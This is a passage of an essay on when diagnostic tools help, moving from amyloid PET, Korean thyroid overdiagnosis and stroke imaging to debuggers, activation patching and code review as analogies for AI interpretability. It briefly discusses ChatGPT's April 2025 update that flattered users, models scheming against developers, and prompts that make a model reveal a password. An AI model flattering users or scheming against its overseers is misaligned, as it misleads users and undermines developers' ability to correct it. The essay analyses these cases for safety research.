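Doctors disagree about whether benefits of this size are worth the trouble and the risk. In the donanemab trial, the threshold for a meaningful change in one patient on the 144-point scale was 5 points for patients with mild cognitive impairment and 9 for those with mild dementia. Both are well above the average difference of about 3 points. But thresholds for individuals are a doubtful way to judge an average over hundreds of people, some of whom may have gained more. Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, instead reports the benefit as a delay in decline of 4.5 months on the 144-point scale and 7.5 months on the 18-point scale.

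The harms are easier to count. In the lecanemab trial, 26.4 per cent of patients on the drug had a reaction to the infusion. Most of the brain swelling caused no symptoms, but 2.8 per cent of patients on the drug had swelling with symptoms, compared with none on placebo. Investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab group to treatment, and one in the placebo group. Patient Care Online's *Donanemab Treatment Linked to Increase Risk of Serious ARIA in Alzheimer Disease* reports that 37.0 per cent of patients on donanemab across its trials had swelling or small bleeds, compared with 14.2 per cent on placebo. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* (2025) argues against prescribing either drug.

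The drugs did change how doctors used amyloid PET. In 2015 the scans had mostly affected advice, but now they determined whether a patient received a drug. The donanemab trial used PET to decide who could enter and, later, when plaques had fallen far enough to stop the infusions. Patients also had five scheduled MRI scans to check for swelling and bleeding, which could lead doctors to pause treatment. According to *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging*, the amount of amyloid before treatment is a poor predictor of who will develop swelling, and a gene variant called APOE ε4 is a better one.

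### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Doctors who found amyloid had no effective treatment to offer. South Korean surgeons had an effective treatment for thyroid cancer but gave it to many people who did not need it.

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. A second test won't reveal the error, as it could with a false alarm, because the patient does have cancer. The error is in predicting that the cancer will do harm. Nobody can tell which patients this prediction was wrong about, because surgeons remove the tumour before anyone can see whether it would have grown.

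South Korea began a national cancer-screening programme in 1999. It did not include the thyroid, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that diagnoses of thyroid cancer had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate had stayed the same, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Welch argued that if screening were saving lives, deaths would have fallen or at least grown more slowly as it spread.

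A real epidemic of thyroid cancer could in principle raise diagnoses without raising deaths, if early treatment saved exactly as many people as the extra cancers would have killed. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) found evidence against this in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*. They reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008. Incidence rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008, and tumours smaller than 20 millimetres made up 94.4 per cent of the increase. Screening accounted for 15.0 per cent of the diagnoses in 1999 and 56.1 per cent in 2008. Doctors investigating symptoms found no more tumours of 30 millimetres or larger than before, although a real epidemic should have produced more of those too.

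Many of the new cancers looked dangerous by the usual signs. Tumours that had spread to nearby lymph nodes or just beyond the gland made up 61.6 per cent of the increase, yet cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly became more common. Local spread, in a tumour found by screening, was evidently a weaker warning than doctors had assumed. (Overdiagnosis may not explain the whole rise in other countries. Park and colleagues cite American and Australian studies in which large or advanced tumours increased as well.)

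Nearly all patients had treatment once they knew they had cancer. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11 per cent had hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that upsets calcium levels, and 2 per cent had a paralysed vocal cord. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid in 66.4 per cent of these patients, and 91.6 per cent received thyroid hormone for more than 90 days.

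Richer Koreans had more thyroid scans, more thyroid cancer diagnoses and more surgical complications, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, but poorer Koreans were more likely to die of the disease. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers used as a check, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. Richer people probably had more thyroid cancer diagnoses because they could pay for more ultrasound scans, since it is hard to think of a reason why wealth would cause thyroid cancer but protect against lung cancer.

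Critics of screening then gained public attention, and the country's thyroid cancer incidence fell from 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, with no visible change in deaths. This comes close to a test of reduced screening, but it is not quite conclusive. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis in which the population's death rate from the disease rose until 2004 and then declined slowly until 2015, so a defender of screening could credit it with part of that decline. Thyroid cancer also grows slowly, so deaths from missed cases might take many years to appear.

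Kim and colleagues worried about a rise in the death rate from thyroid cancer, from 0.76 deaths per 1,000 person-years among patients diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. (One person-year is one patient followed for one year.) They suggest that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous cancers.

But the rate also depends on who counts as a patient. If 10 of 1,000 patients die and screening adds another 1,000 people with harmless tumours, the death rate per patient halves. It doubles again when screening stops, though the number of deaths never changes. The death rate within a year of diagnosis was lowest for patients diagnosed in 2012–2014 and higher by similar amounts before and after, which is roughly what such dilution would produce. Kim and colleagues followed patients only to the end of 2019, so the average for the 2018 group includes few of the later, safer years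 that would lower it. Their data also lack tumour stage, so they cannot rule out missed cancers.

Diagnoses fell, but not to their earlier level. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* (2026) counts 3,407 new thyroid cancers in South Korea in 1999 and 35,440 in 2023. Overdiagnosis also occurred in other countries. ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic* reports an International Agency for Research on Cancer estimate that 470,000 women and 90,000 men were overdiagnosed in 12 countries.

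An AI model could have the equivalent of a harmless thyroid tumour, such as a feature for lying that it uses only to summarise crime novels. The label "lying" would be correct, so checking it more carefully would not show that the feature is harmless. The Koreans discovered their mistake by comparing diagnoses with deaths, and inspectors would similarly need to compare the features they flag with what models go on to do.

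### Whole-body scans for healthy people

Private companies now sell whole-body MRI scans to people with no symptoms, which is close to the broad checkup Amodei has in mind. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (2026) reports that such scans detect cancer in 1 to 2 per cent of people and something unexpected in up to 97 per cent. Nobody yet has data on whether people who buy these scans live longer.

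*Whole-body MRI, healthcare ethics and access equity* (Krzyuy, Welling and da Costa, 2026) criticises the disproportion between those figures. *Reply to Letter to the Editor* (Guniganti and Kierans, 2026) answers that only 10 to 25 per cent of scans have a finding that is clinically significant or needs follow-up, and that a clear report from a nurse practitioner prevents most of the needless worry. That range still implies a good deal of extra medical care. Of 1,000 healthy people, 100 to 250 would have such a finding and, at the pooled detection rate of 1.57 per cent, about 16 would have cancer. Between 6 and 16 per cent of the people with such a finding would therefore have cancer, though some of the others might have a different condition worth treating.

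The 1.57 per cent detection rate comes from a review that called it modest. Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides (2025), who work for Prenuvo, a company that sells the scans, dispute that description in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI*. They point out that mammography detects cancer in about 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of screens and lung CT in about 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. The comparison is accurate but doesn't show that whole-body MRI is as useful. Korean clinics also had a high detection rate. A programme can raise its rate by finding dangerous cancers earlier or by finding more harmless ones, and we can only distinguish the two by counting deaths or cases of serious illness.

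### Better pictures of painful backs

A scan can also find more without much helping or harming patients. TheNNT's *MRI vs. Plain X-Ray Imaging* summarises a randomised trial in the Seattle area of 380 adults with low back pain whose doctors had ordered an X-ray. Half had a rapid MRI scan instead. MRI shows discs, nerves and other soft tissue that X-rays miss, and these patients received many more diagnoses. None was a condition that calls for urgent action, such as a cancer that had spread to the spine, an abscess or a compressed spinal cord.

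A year later, the average disability score (higher is worse) was 9.34 in the MRI group and 8.75 in the X-ray group, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten patients in the MRI group had back surgery, compared with four in the X-ray group. That difference might also be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if extra findings led to extra operations. Care cost an average of $2,380 with MRI and $2,059 with X-rays. Patients and doctors found the MRI slightly more reassuring.

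The trial compared two kinds of image, so it can't show how either compares with no imaging. The better picture probably didn't help because a worn or bulging disc is not necessarily the cause of a patient's pain, and finding one makes little difference to the advice most patients get. Such discs are common in people who have no pain, and become more common with age.

### Stroke, multiple sclerosis and lung cancer

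Brain scans for stroke are the strongest case of better diagnosis helping patients. Most strokes occur when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and most of the rest when a blood vessel bursts. The two can look identical at the bedside. A drug that dissolves clots can restore the blood supply if the cause is a clot, but it can make a bleed fatal. A CT scan shows fresh blood within minutes, so the doctor can choose the treatment while it can still work.

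The 1995 NINDS trial showed that the clot-dissolving drug tPA helped stroke patients who received it within three hours of their first symptoms, after a CT scan had ruled out bleeding in the brain. The drug itself caused brain bleeding in some patients, but more patients recovered with little or no disability on the drug than on a placebo. Without the scan, doctors could hardly have used the drug, because they would not have known which patients were already bleeding and would be harmed by it.

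Many patients reach hospital too late for a three-hour limit, or wake up with symptoms and cannot say when the stroke began. The amount of brain that survives a blocked artery also varies, because in some people other vessels are better able to supply the affected area. Newer scans can distinguish dead tissue from tissue that is short of blood but still alive. The DAWN and DEFUSE 3 trials used this difference to select patients many hours after their strokes, and doctors then removed the clot from some of them with a device threaded through an artery. A larger share of these patients could live independently afterwards than of similar patients who received only standard medical care.

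In these two trials the image replaced a cruder rule, the number of hours since the stroke began. The trials showed that the procedure works for patients with a favourable scan, but they did not test whether it works for other patients, because they enrolled none. A trial that enrols only people who pass a test cannot establish by itself how strict the test should be.

Multiple sclerosis shows how scans can help patients indirectly, by speeding up drug research. The disease damages the insulation around nerve fibres and causes attacks, or relapses, which may be many months apart. MRI shows new areas of damage, called lesions, much more often than patients have relapses. A trial needs enough events to show that a drug reduces them, so counting lesions instead of relapses means it can enrol fewer patients or finish sooner.

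Suppose a patient has a relapse every two years on average but develops five new lesions a year. A trial that needs 100 events in its placebo group would then need 200 patient-years if it counted relapses and 20 if it counted lesions. These rates are invented, and the real reduction is smaller because some patients develop far more lesions than others. Researchers used lesion counts to pick out promising drugs in short trials, then checked in longer ones that the drugs also reduced relapses. Lesion counts were useful because drugs that strongly reduced lesions tended to reduce relapses too. The link between clearing amyloid plaques and slowing Alzheimer's was much weaker, and it took nearly two decades from the first amyloid image to find drugs that did both.

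Lung-cancer screening is closer to the Korean case, since it also looks for tumours in people without symptoms, and it shows that such screening can save lives. In large randomised trials, fewer people died of lung cancer among those offered low-dose CT scans than among those who were not, even though most of the suspicious findings turned out not to be cancer.

Lung screening differs from the thyroid scans in several ways. The trials enrolled heavy smokers and former smokers, who have a high risk of a cancer that often kills. Surgeons can cure many early lung cancers but few late ones. Radiologists also don't have to send everyone with a small nodule for surgery, because they can scan again after some months to see whether it has grown. Growth is a better sign of danger than presence alone, so waiting filters out many harmless nodules with little harm to patients. Lung screening still overdiagnoses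 some people, but the trials suggest that the deaths it prevents outweigh this for those at high risk.

### When a scan is worth having

A calculation shows what these cases have in common. Suppose that 80 of 100 stroke patients have a clot and 20 have a bleed, and that all the bleed patients would recover without the drug. The drug prevents disability in one in ten clot patients but disables half of the bleed patients. (These figures are also invented.) If doctors treat everyone, they prevent 8 disabilities and cause 10, so treating nobody would be better. If a perfect scan identifies the clot patients, doctors can treat only them, preventing 8 disabilities and causing none.

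In general, let p be the share of patients whom the treatment helps, b the average benefit to each of them, and h the average harm to each of the others. Treating everyone gives pb − (1 − p)h per patient, and treating nobody gives 0. A perfect scan lets doctors treat only those who benefit, which gives pb. The value of the scan is the improvement over the better of the two blanket policies:

value = pb − max(0, pb − (1 − p)h) = min(pb, (1 − p)h)

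The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the scan is worth nothing if either is zero. If no treatment works, b is zero, as it was for Alzheimer's plaques in 2004. If the treatment is harmless and cheap, h is close to zero and doctors may as well give it to everyone. If nearly all patients are alike, p is close to 0 or 1 and one policy suits almost all of them. That is roughly the position with ordinary back pain, where very few patients have a condition that needs urgent treatment. (The formula leaves out the cost of the scan, and any comfort or distress that people get from knowing the result.)

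Real scans make mistakes. With sensitivity s and specificity c, treating everyone who tests positive gives an average net benefit of spb − (1 − c)(1 − p)h. For the 100 stroke patients, a scan with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity would save 7.2 people and harm 0.5, still far better than treating all or none. But however sharp its picture, a scan adds nothing if a positive result is equally common in the patients who would benefit and those who would not. In that case s equals 1 − c, and the net benefit is only a fraction s of that from treating everyone.

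Thyroid ultrasound in South Korea came close to this. The scan and follow-up biopsy were good at finding cancer but poor at separating cancers that would kill from those that would not. In the formula, "ill" has to mean "would come to harm without treatment", and a test can have high specificity for cancer but very low specificity for harm.

A diagnosis helps when an effective treatment exists, the finding predicts who will come to harm without treatment, and the doctor's choice depends on the finding.

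| Case | Effective treatment | Finding predicts harm | Choice depends on finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid PET before the antibodies | No | Partly | Mostly advice and symptom relief |
| Amyloid PET with the antibodies | Modest | Partly | Yes |
| Thyroid ultrasound in South Korea | Yes, for dangerous cancers | Poorly | Yes, but nearly all had treatment |
| MRI for ordinary back pain | Little that targets the finding | Poorly | Rarely |
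| CT and later scans for stroke | Yes | Well | Yes |
| Lung CT for heavy smokers | Yes, if early | Fairly well, with repeat scans | Yes |

If doctors respond sensibly to what they find, as the formula assumes, free information can never make patients worse off. Korean patients ended up worse off because a finding of cancer led almost automatically to surgery. Welch proposed looking less often and monitoring small tumours without treating them. Hospitals offered monitoring before many patients wanted it, and he sympathised with those patients, since it is hard to do nothing about a cancer once a doctor has diagnosed it.

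Unlike doctors, AI developers can discard a faulty model and train another, as in the second chance that Olah described, so a finding can be useful to them even when they have no targeted cure. In that case, b is what they gain by not releasing the faulty model, and h is the loss from discarding a sound one, which may be very large for a large model. The finding still has to predict that the model would do harm, and a company that would release the model whatever the scan showed would gain nothing from scanning it.

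## How debuggers work and what they leave to the programmer

Once programmers know which line of a program is wrong, they can usually rewrite it, whereas doctors often find diseases they cannot cure. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller describes the search for the cause as the main part of debugging. He illustrates the scale of that search with a snapshot of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler held 42,991 variables at that moment, and a full run passes through millions or billions of such moments.

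### Stopping a program to look inside

A debugger lets the programmer examine a few of a program's variables at a time. The manual for GDB, a widely used debugger, lists four main functions: starting a program under chosen conditions, stopping it at a chosen point, examining what has happened, and changing something to try a correction.

A breakpoint stops the program whenever it reaches a chosen line. The programmer can attach a condition so that the program stops there only if, for example, a customer's balance is negative. GDB also has watchpoints, which stop the program when a chosen value changes. They help when the programmer knows that a value ends up wrong but not which of several thousand lines changes it.

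A program consists largely of functions that call one another, and a stack trace lists the calls still in progress when the program stopped. Parnin and Orso, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, give an example from NanoXML, a library that reads XML documents. The program stopped because a closing tag did not match its opening tag. One was "ns:Bar" and the other was ":Bar". The function that reports mismatched tags is at the top of the trace, the parsing functions that led to it are below, and the start of the program is at the bottom. The trace shows where the mismatch was detected, but if an earlier function dropped the "ns" and then finished, the trace does not include it.

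### An average that comes out wrong

Suppose a programmer writes a function to average three numbers:

```
average(a, b, c):
    total = a + b + c
    count = 2
    return total / count
```

A user enters 2, 4 and 6, and a function returns 6. The programmer sets a breakpoint on the function's last line, runs it again with the same numbers and reads the values of the variables.

| | Value in the debugger | Correct value |
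|---|---|---|
| total | 12 | 12 |
| count | 2 | 3 |
| result | 6 | 4 |

The defect is the 2 in the line that sets the count. When the program runs that line, it stores a wrong value in memory, which Zeller calls an infection. The division passes the error on to the result, and the failure is the 6 that the user sees.

The debugger supplies the middle column of the table but not the right-hand one. The programmer has to know that the average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, because that isn't stated anywhere in the code. Dividing by 2 can even be correct, as when a statistician estimates the variance of a population from three measurements. Zeller writes that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", so programmers have to decide whether a surprising result is what they wanted.

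Reading the variables also doesn't prove that the count caused the failure. For Zeller, the cause of a failure is the smallest difference between the failed run and the most similar run that would have succeeded, and only an experiment can establish it. The programmer can use the debugger to change the count to 3, let the function continue and see whether it returns 4. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller describes such investigations as a sequence of hypothesis, prediction, experiment, observation and conclusion.

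Even after a successful experiment, the programmer has to choose a repair. Changing the last line to "return total / 3" also gives 4, but it leaves the wrong count in place for any line added later that uses it. Changing the count to 3 is better, but the function will fail again if it ever has to average four numbers. Zeller recommends the most general fix available, which here means counting the inputs.

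A defect may not show on every input. The faulty function returns the correct average for −3, 0 and 3 because their total is 0. A programmer who tested only those numbers would have no reason to open the debugger.

So debugging requires that someone has observed a failure, can reproduce it, and knows what the correct result should have been. The averaging function meets all three conditions easily. Larger programs often don't, and programmers have built tools to help reproduce failures.

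### Recording a failure and replaying it

Some programs fail once in a hundred runs because the result depends on exactly when a message arrives or which of two tasks finishes first. Pausing such a program at a breakpoint changes the timing, which can make the failure disappear.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that captures such a failure when it happens. It began at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A processor that starts from the same state and receives the same data will nearly always do the same thing, so rr needs to record only what reaches the program from outside, mainly the operating system's replies to its requests and the exact points at which something interrupted it. During replay, rr supplies the same replies and interruptions at the same points, and the program's memory goes through almost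 exactly the same states.

Programmers can then stop where the wrong value appears, set a watchpoint on it and run the program in reverse to the line that last changed it. The debugger does this by returning to an earlier saved state and replaying from there. This can save days when debugging a browser, though it would save only seconds on the averaging function.

Recording a program with rr makes it take less than twice as long to run if the program does little in parallel, and far longer if it does a lot. rr runs tasks one at a time so that it doesn't have to record how they interfere with each other, but this also keeps certain bugs from appearing during recording. Many developers still use rr every day, on programs as large as Firefox and LibreOffice.

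### Cutting a failing input down to size

A programmer who can reproduce a failure may still not know which part of the input matters. In July 1999 Mozilla's bug database held more than 370 open reports that nobody had simplified, and the product managers appealed for volunteers to simplify them. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the simplification with an algorithm called delta debugging.

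The algorithm removes part of the input, runs the program and keeps the smaller input if it still fails. Suppose that a file has eight lines and that the program crashes only if the file contains both line 3 and line 6. The search then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm tries each half of the file. Neither crashes the program, because line 3 is in one half and line 6 in the other.
2. It divides the file into quarters. No quarter causes a crash by itself, but the file still does so without lines 1 and 2, so the algorithm drops them.
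3. It finds that it can drop lines 7 and 8 as well, which leaves lines 3 to 6.
4. It tries single lines and drops line 4, then line 5.
5. Removing either of the remaining lines stops the crash, so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm might have to try almost every combination of lines to be certain of finding the smallest input that still causes the failure. There are 256 combinations of eight lines and 2⁸⁹⁶ of 896 lines. The algorithm therefore stops when it reaches an input from which removing any one piece would make the failure disappear.

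In one case, Mozilla crashed when someone printed a web page with 896 lines of code. After 57 tests, the algorithm had reduced the page to a single SELECT tag, which creates a menu. In another case, the browser crashed after 95 user actions, only 3 of which mattered. The two cases together took 139 tests and 35 minutes on a PC of the time.

Software can recognise a crash, so nobody had to watch. To run delta debugging on the averaging function, a programmer would first have to write a test that contains the correct answer. Shortening a long prompt that makes a language model misbehave would also require a test. Software can check whether the model reveals a password and shorten the prompt automatically, but someone must decide what counts as flattery before software can test for it.

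### Ranked lists of suspicious lines

Other tools try to point to the defect itself. One called Tarantula compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests, and gives each line a score:

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

The tool scores each line as F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that do. A line that runs in every failing test and in one passing test out of ten scores 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A line that runs in every test scores 0.5. The tool then lists the lines from most to least suspicious.

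Researchers had usually judged such tools by how high they ranked the faulty line. In 2011 Parnin and Orso tested whether the lists helped people. In their main experiment, 24 graduate students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One bug made a square block in a version of Tetris rise when the player tried to rotate it, and the other was the tag error in NanoXML. Each student had the ranked list for one bug and only ordinary tools for the other.

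| Average time in minutes and seconds | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, the ten students who solved both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. Parnin and Orso chose those ten students after seeing how everyone performed, which makes the result less convincing. However, a pilot study had also found that the list helped with Tetris. They had expected the list to help more with the harder bug, but it did not.

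They then moved the faulty lines to different places in the list for some of another ten students. Moving the NanoXML line up from 83rd place to 16th did not make students faster. They averaged 18:30, compared with 15:12 for those who had the original list, though with so few people the difference could be chance.

Position may have mattered so little because students often did not recognise the faulty line when they saw it. In the logs of the main experiment, only one of the ten students who clicked on that line stopped using the tool at that point. The other nine carried on for another ten minutes on average. A line of code seldom looks wrong unless the programmer knows what values it receives and what should come out. Many students also skipped around the list looking for lines that fitted a theory they already had, and several gave up on it after too many false alarms.

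The list was somewhat useful as a starting point and may also have led to better repairs. Several students who had only ordinary tools for the Tetris bug changed the code that rotates the blocks, which hid the failure without fixing the defect. Nobody with the list proposed this. But the study covered only two bugs, in programs the students did not know. The NanoXML bug also came with a stack trace, which gave everyone a starting point, so the list could add less. A later study by Xie and colleagues, which used 17 debugging tasks, found that this kind of tool can weaken programmers' ability to find faults.

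Parnin and Orso describe a more successful tool called Whyline. A programmer clicks on something on the screen and asks, for example, why a rectangle is blue. Whyline shows the statements responsible, and the programmer can then ask about those. In a study of 20 people and two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with a traditional debugger. Whyline lets programmers follow a chain of causes, whereas Tarantula gives them a set of unconnected places in the code. The autoencoder tool in AuditBench, which gave an AI agent lists of active features and helped it very little, is closer to Tarantula.

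### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers can also follow causes, using a technique that resembles changing the count from 2 to 3. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a network's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) sets it out as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. For the question about Dallas, whose answer is Austin, the runs could be:

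1. Researchers ask the network for the capital of the state containing Oakland, and save its activations. The answer is Sacramento.
2. They ask the same question about Dallas. The answer is Austin.
3. They ask about Dallas again, but replace the activations at one layer and one word with those saved from the Oakland run.

If the third run's answer moves towards Sacramento, the activations the researchers replaced carry information about which state the question concerns. If it stays at Austin, the network probably holds that information somewhere else. Researchers can repeat the third run for every layer and word to map where the information is at each stage of the calculation.

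Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made a more selective change in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, their study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model works out the state before the capital. If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features would have made no difference.

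Patching meets Zeller's demand for an experiment, and a network's calculation is much easier to repeat than a browser session. A developer who keeps the weights, the prompt and the random choices made during the run can reproduce it almost exactly. But patching shows only what caused an output, and the researcher must judge whether that output is wrong. Researchers know from geography that Austin is correct. If the model had answered "Houston", they could have used patching to trace the mistake, just as the programmer traced the 6. When a model responds to a lonely user with three paragraphs of sympathy, it is much harder to say what the correct response would have been.

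### Should developers aim for a full debugger?

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that AI developers need the equivalent of stack traces and a view of a program's variables. Goodfire is a company that builds interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Its main example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, after which the chatbot flattered users extravagantly and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off". Goodfire thinks that with better tools the company could have traced this impression to a definite change in behaviour and then to its cause, in the model or in the training data. (It also proposes comparing a model's internals before and after an update.)

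The testers' impression was a surprise in Zeller's sense. A debugger might have shown that a feature connected with praise had become stronger. That would have been much more useful than vague unease, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much praise was too much.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares it to moving from print statements to a debugger. A programmer using print statements adds a line to display a value, runs the program, and repeats, each time getting a little information that may be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer notices several false assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to help most when developers can't tell what they need to know from a model's behaviour, for example when they suspect it of scheming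 against them. He also thinks it would make fixes last longer. Developers who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, like someone who gets a broken program to run by changing settings at random.

Gao gives some evidence that the field is making progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this in new models trained to be easy to read, and Gao can only guess that the method will extend to existing ones. He also acknowledges that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

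One reader objected in the comments that full understanding is out of reach because the world is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Gao might reply that a person needs to understand only the parts relevant to a particular question. The reader countered that, to be sure of the answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. Gao could then ask only for strong evidence instead of certainty. The reader used to be more optimistic about that, but pointed to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. The reader also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest goal ambitious.

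The reader is probably right about full understanding, but debugging doesn't require it. Programmers fix compilers without knowing what all 42,991 variables are for, because they can trace one wrong value to its source and mostly ignore the rest. The comparison with debuggers therefore supports trying to trace individual errors, which is a narrower aim than Gao's. Even this may be hard, since programmers can ignore the rest of a program only if it doesn't change the value they are following, and self-repair suggests that the rest of a network may change it.

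### Where a network stores a fact and where to change it

A programmer who has located a defect normally repairs it there. Researchers hoped to correct a network's factual errors in the same way, by finding the layer that stores a fact and editing its weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

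They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model continued with "Seattle" with a probability of 92.3 per cent. When the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1 per cent. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back:

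tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

For example, if restoring certain layers brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 46.2 per cent, their tracing effect would be 0.461 / 0.922, or one half. A high value suggests that the restored layers contribute much of the information.

The researchers edited the facts with a method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a different answer. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 of GPT-J based on average causal tracing results. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how well an edit there worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, though it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing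 results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and ROME was a poor test of whether location matters. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

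Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, dividing by 3 in the last line of the averaging function gives the right answer, although the defect is in the line above. In their view, causal tracing still shows where information travels during a calculation, but that is a different question from where a change would be most effective. They tested only short factual sentences and two models, both small by current standards.

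Later studies mostly agree. Researchers often defend a claim about location by editing that location and showing that the behaviour changes. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a way to find the best possible edit at any given location. In one example, such edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model, which casts doubt on that defence. The same doubt applies to the Golden Gate demonstration.

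The location a trace identifies may change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three differently worded prompts, and the results pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. This is only one fact, but a developer who wanted to change it would have had three layers to choose from.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for two models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word after another. In one, LLaDA, the layers that mattered most in tracing were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing had picked out. The researchers therefore chose where to edit by trying edits at different words and layers and measuring which worked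 best.

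## Why code review misses defects and hidden sabotage

A debugger becomes useful once somebody has noticed a failure. In code review, a programmer other than the author reads the code before it goes into use, and may find a defect before it causes a failure. Review is therefore the closest thing in software to the checkup Amodei wants for AI models, a checkup that should find problems nobody has reported.

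### Fagan's inspections at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure that Fagan had introduced at IBM. Four people usually took part: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studied the documents alone. They then met, and one of them explained the program piece by piece until the group had covered all its logic. The moderator noted each error, and the group moved on without looking for a solution. Teams found fewer errors after about two hours, so Fagan advised them to stop then and meet again later.

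Afterwards the programmer corrected the errors and the moderator checked the corrections. If more than 5 per cent of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again. This complete inspection loop depended on a written specification. Fagan defined an error as anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or previously specified results. He also found that people had to learn to find errors, so he gave them checklists of the common types and the signs of each.

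The insurance company Aetna tried the procedure on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and testing found another 8 per thousand. No more turned up in the acceptance test or in six months of use, so inspections had caught 82 per cent of the known errors. In a systems programming case, they caught about two thirds. In another comparison, inspected code had 38 per cent fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser group discussion.

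These percentages count only errors that somebody eventually found. A defect that appears only with very unusual input would be missing from both the 38 and the 8. Fagan also warns that the results depend on many factors and do not represent every situation. One inspection of systems code took a team of four a combined total of about 90 to 100 hours. Fagan argued that inspections recovered their cost, because fixing an error late in a project can cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early.

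### What a reviewer sees today

Most programmers now use a much lighter form of review. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google, where every change to the main body of code is reviewed. The author sends a change to a reviewer, who sees a "diff", a display of the lines added, removed or altered. The reviewer leaves questions and comments on particular lines, and the author revises the code or replies. Automated bug-finding programs also add comments. When satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me".

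The records cover about 9 million changes. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. The whole review process took a median of under four hours, and most of that was presumably waiting, since developers spent only about three hours a week reviewing. More than 80 per cent of changes needed at most one round of corrections.

A reviewer may approve a change to a program without having read the rest of it. Suppose someone changes the averaging function from the previous section to add up four numbers instead of three, but doesn't update the count it divides by. The diff shows the new total, which is correct. If the line that sets the count is in another file, it doesn't appear in the diff, and the reviewer will miss the defect unless they know about that line or think to ask.

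### What reviewers find

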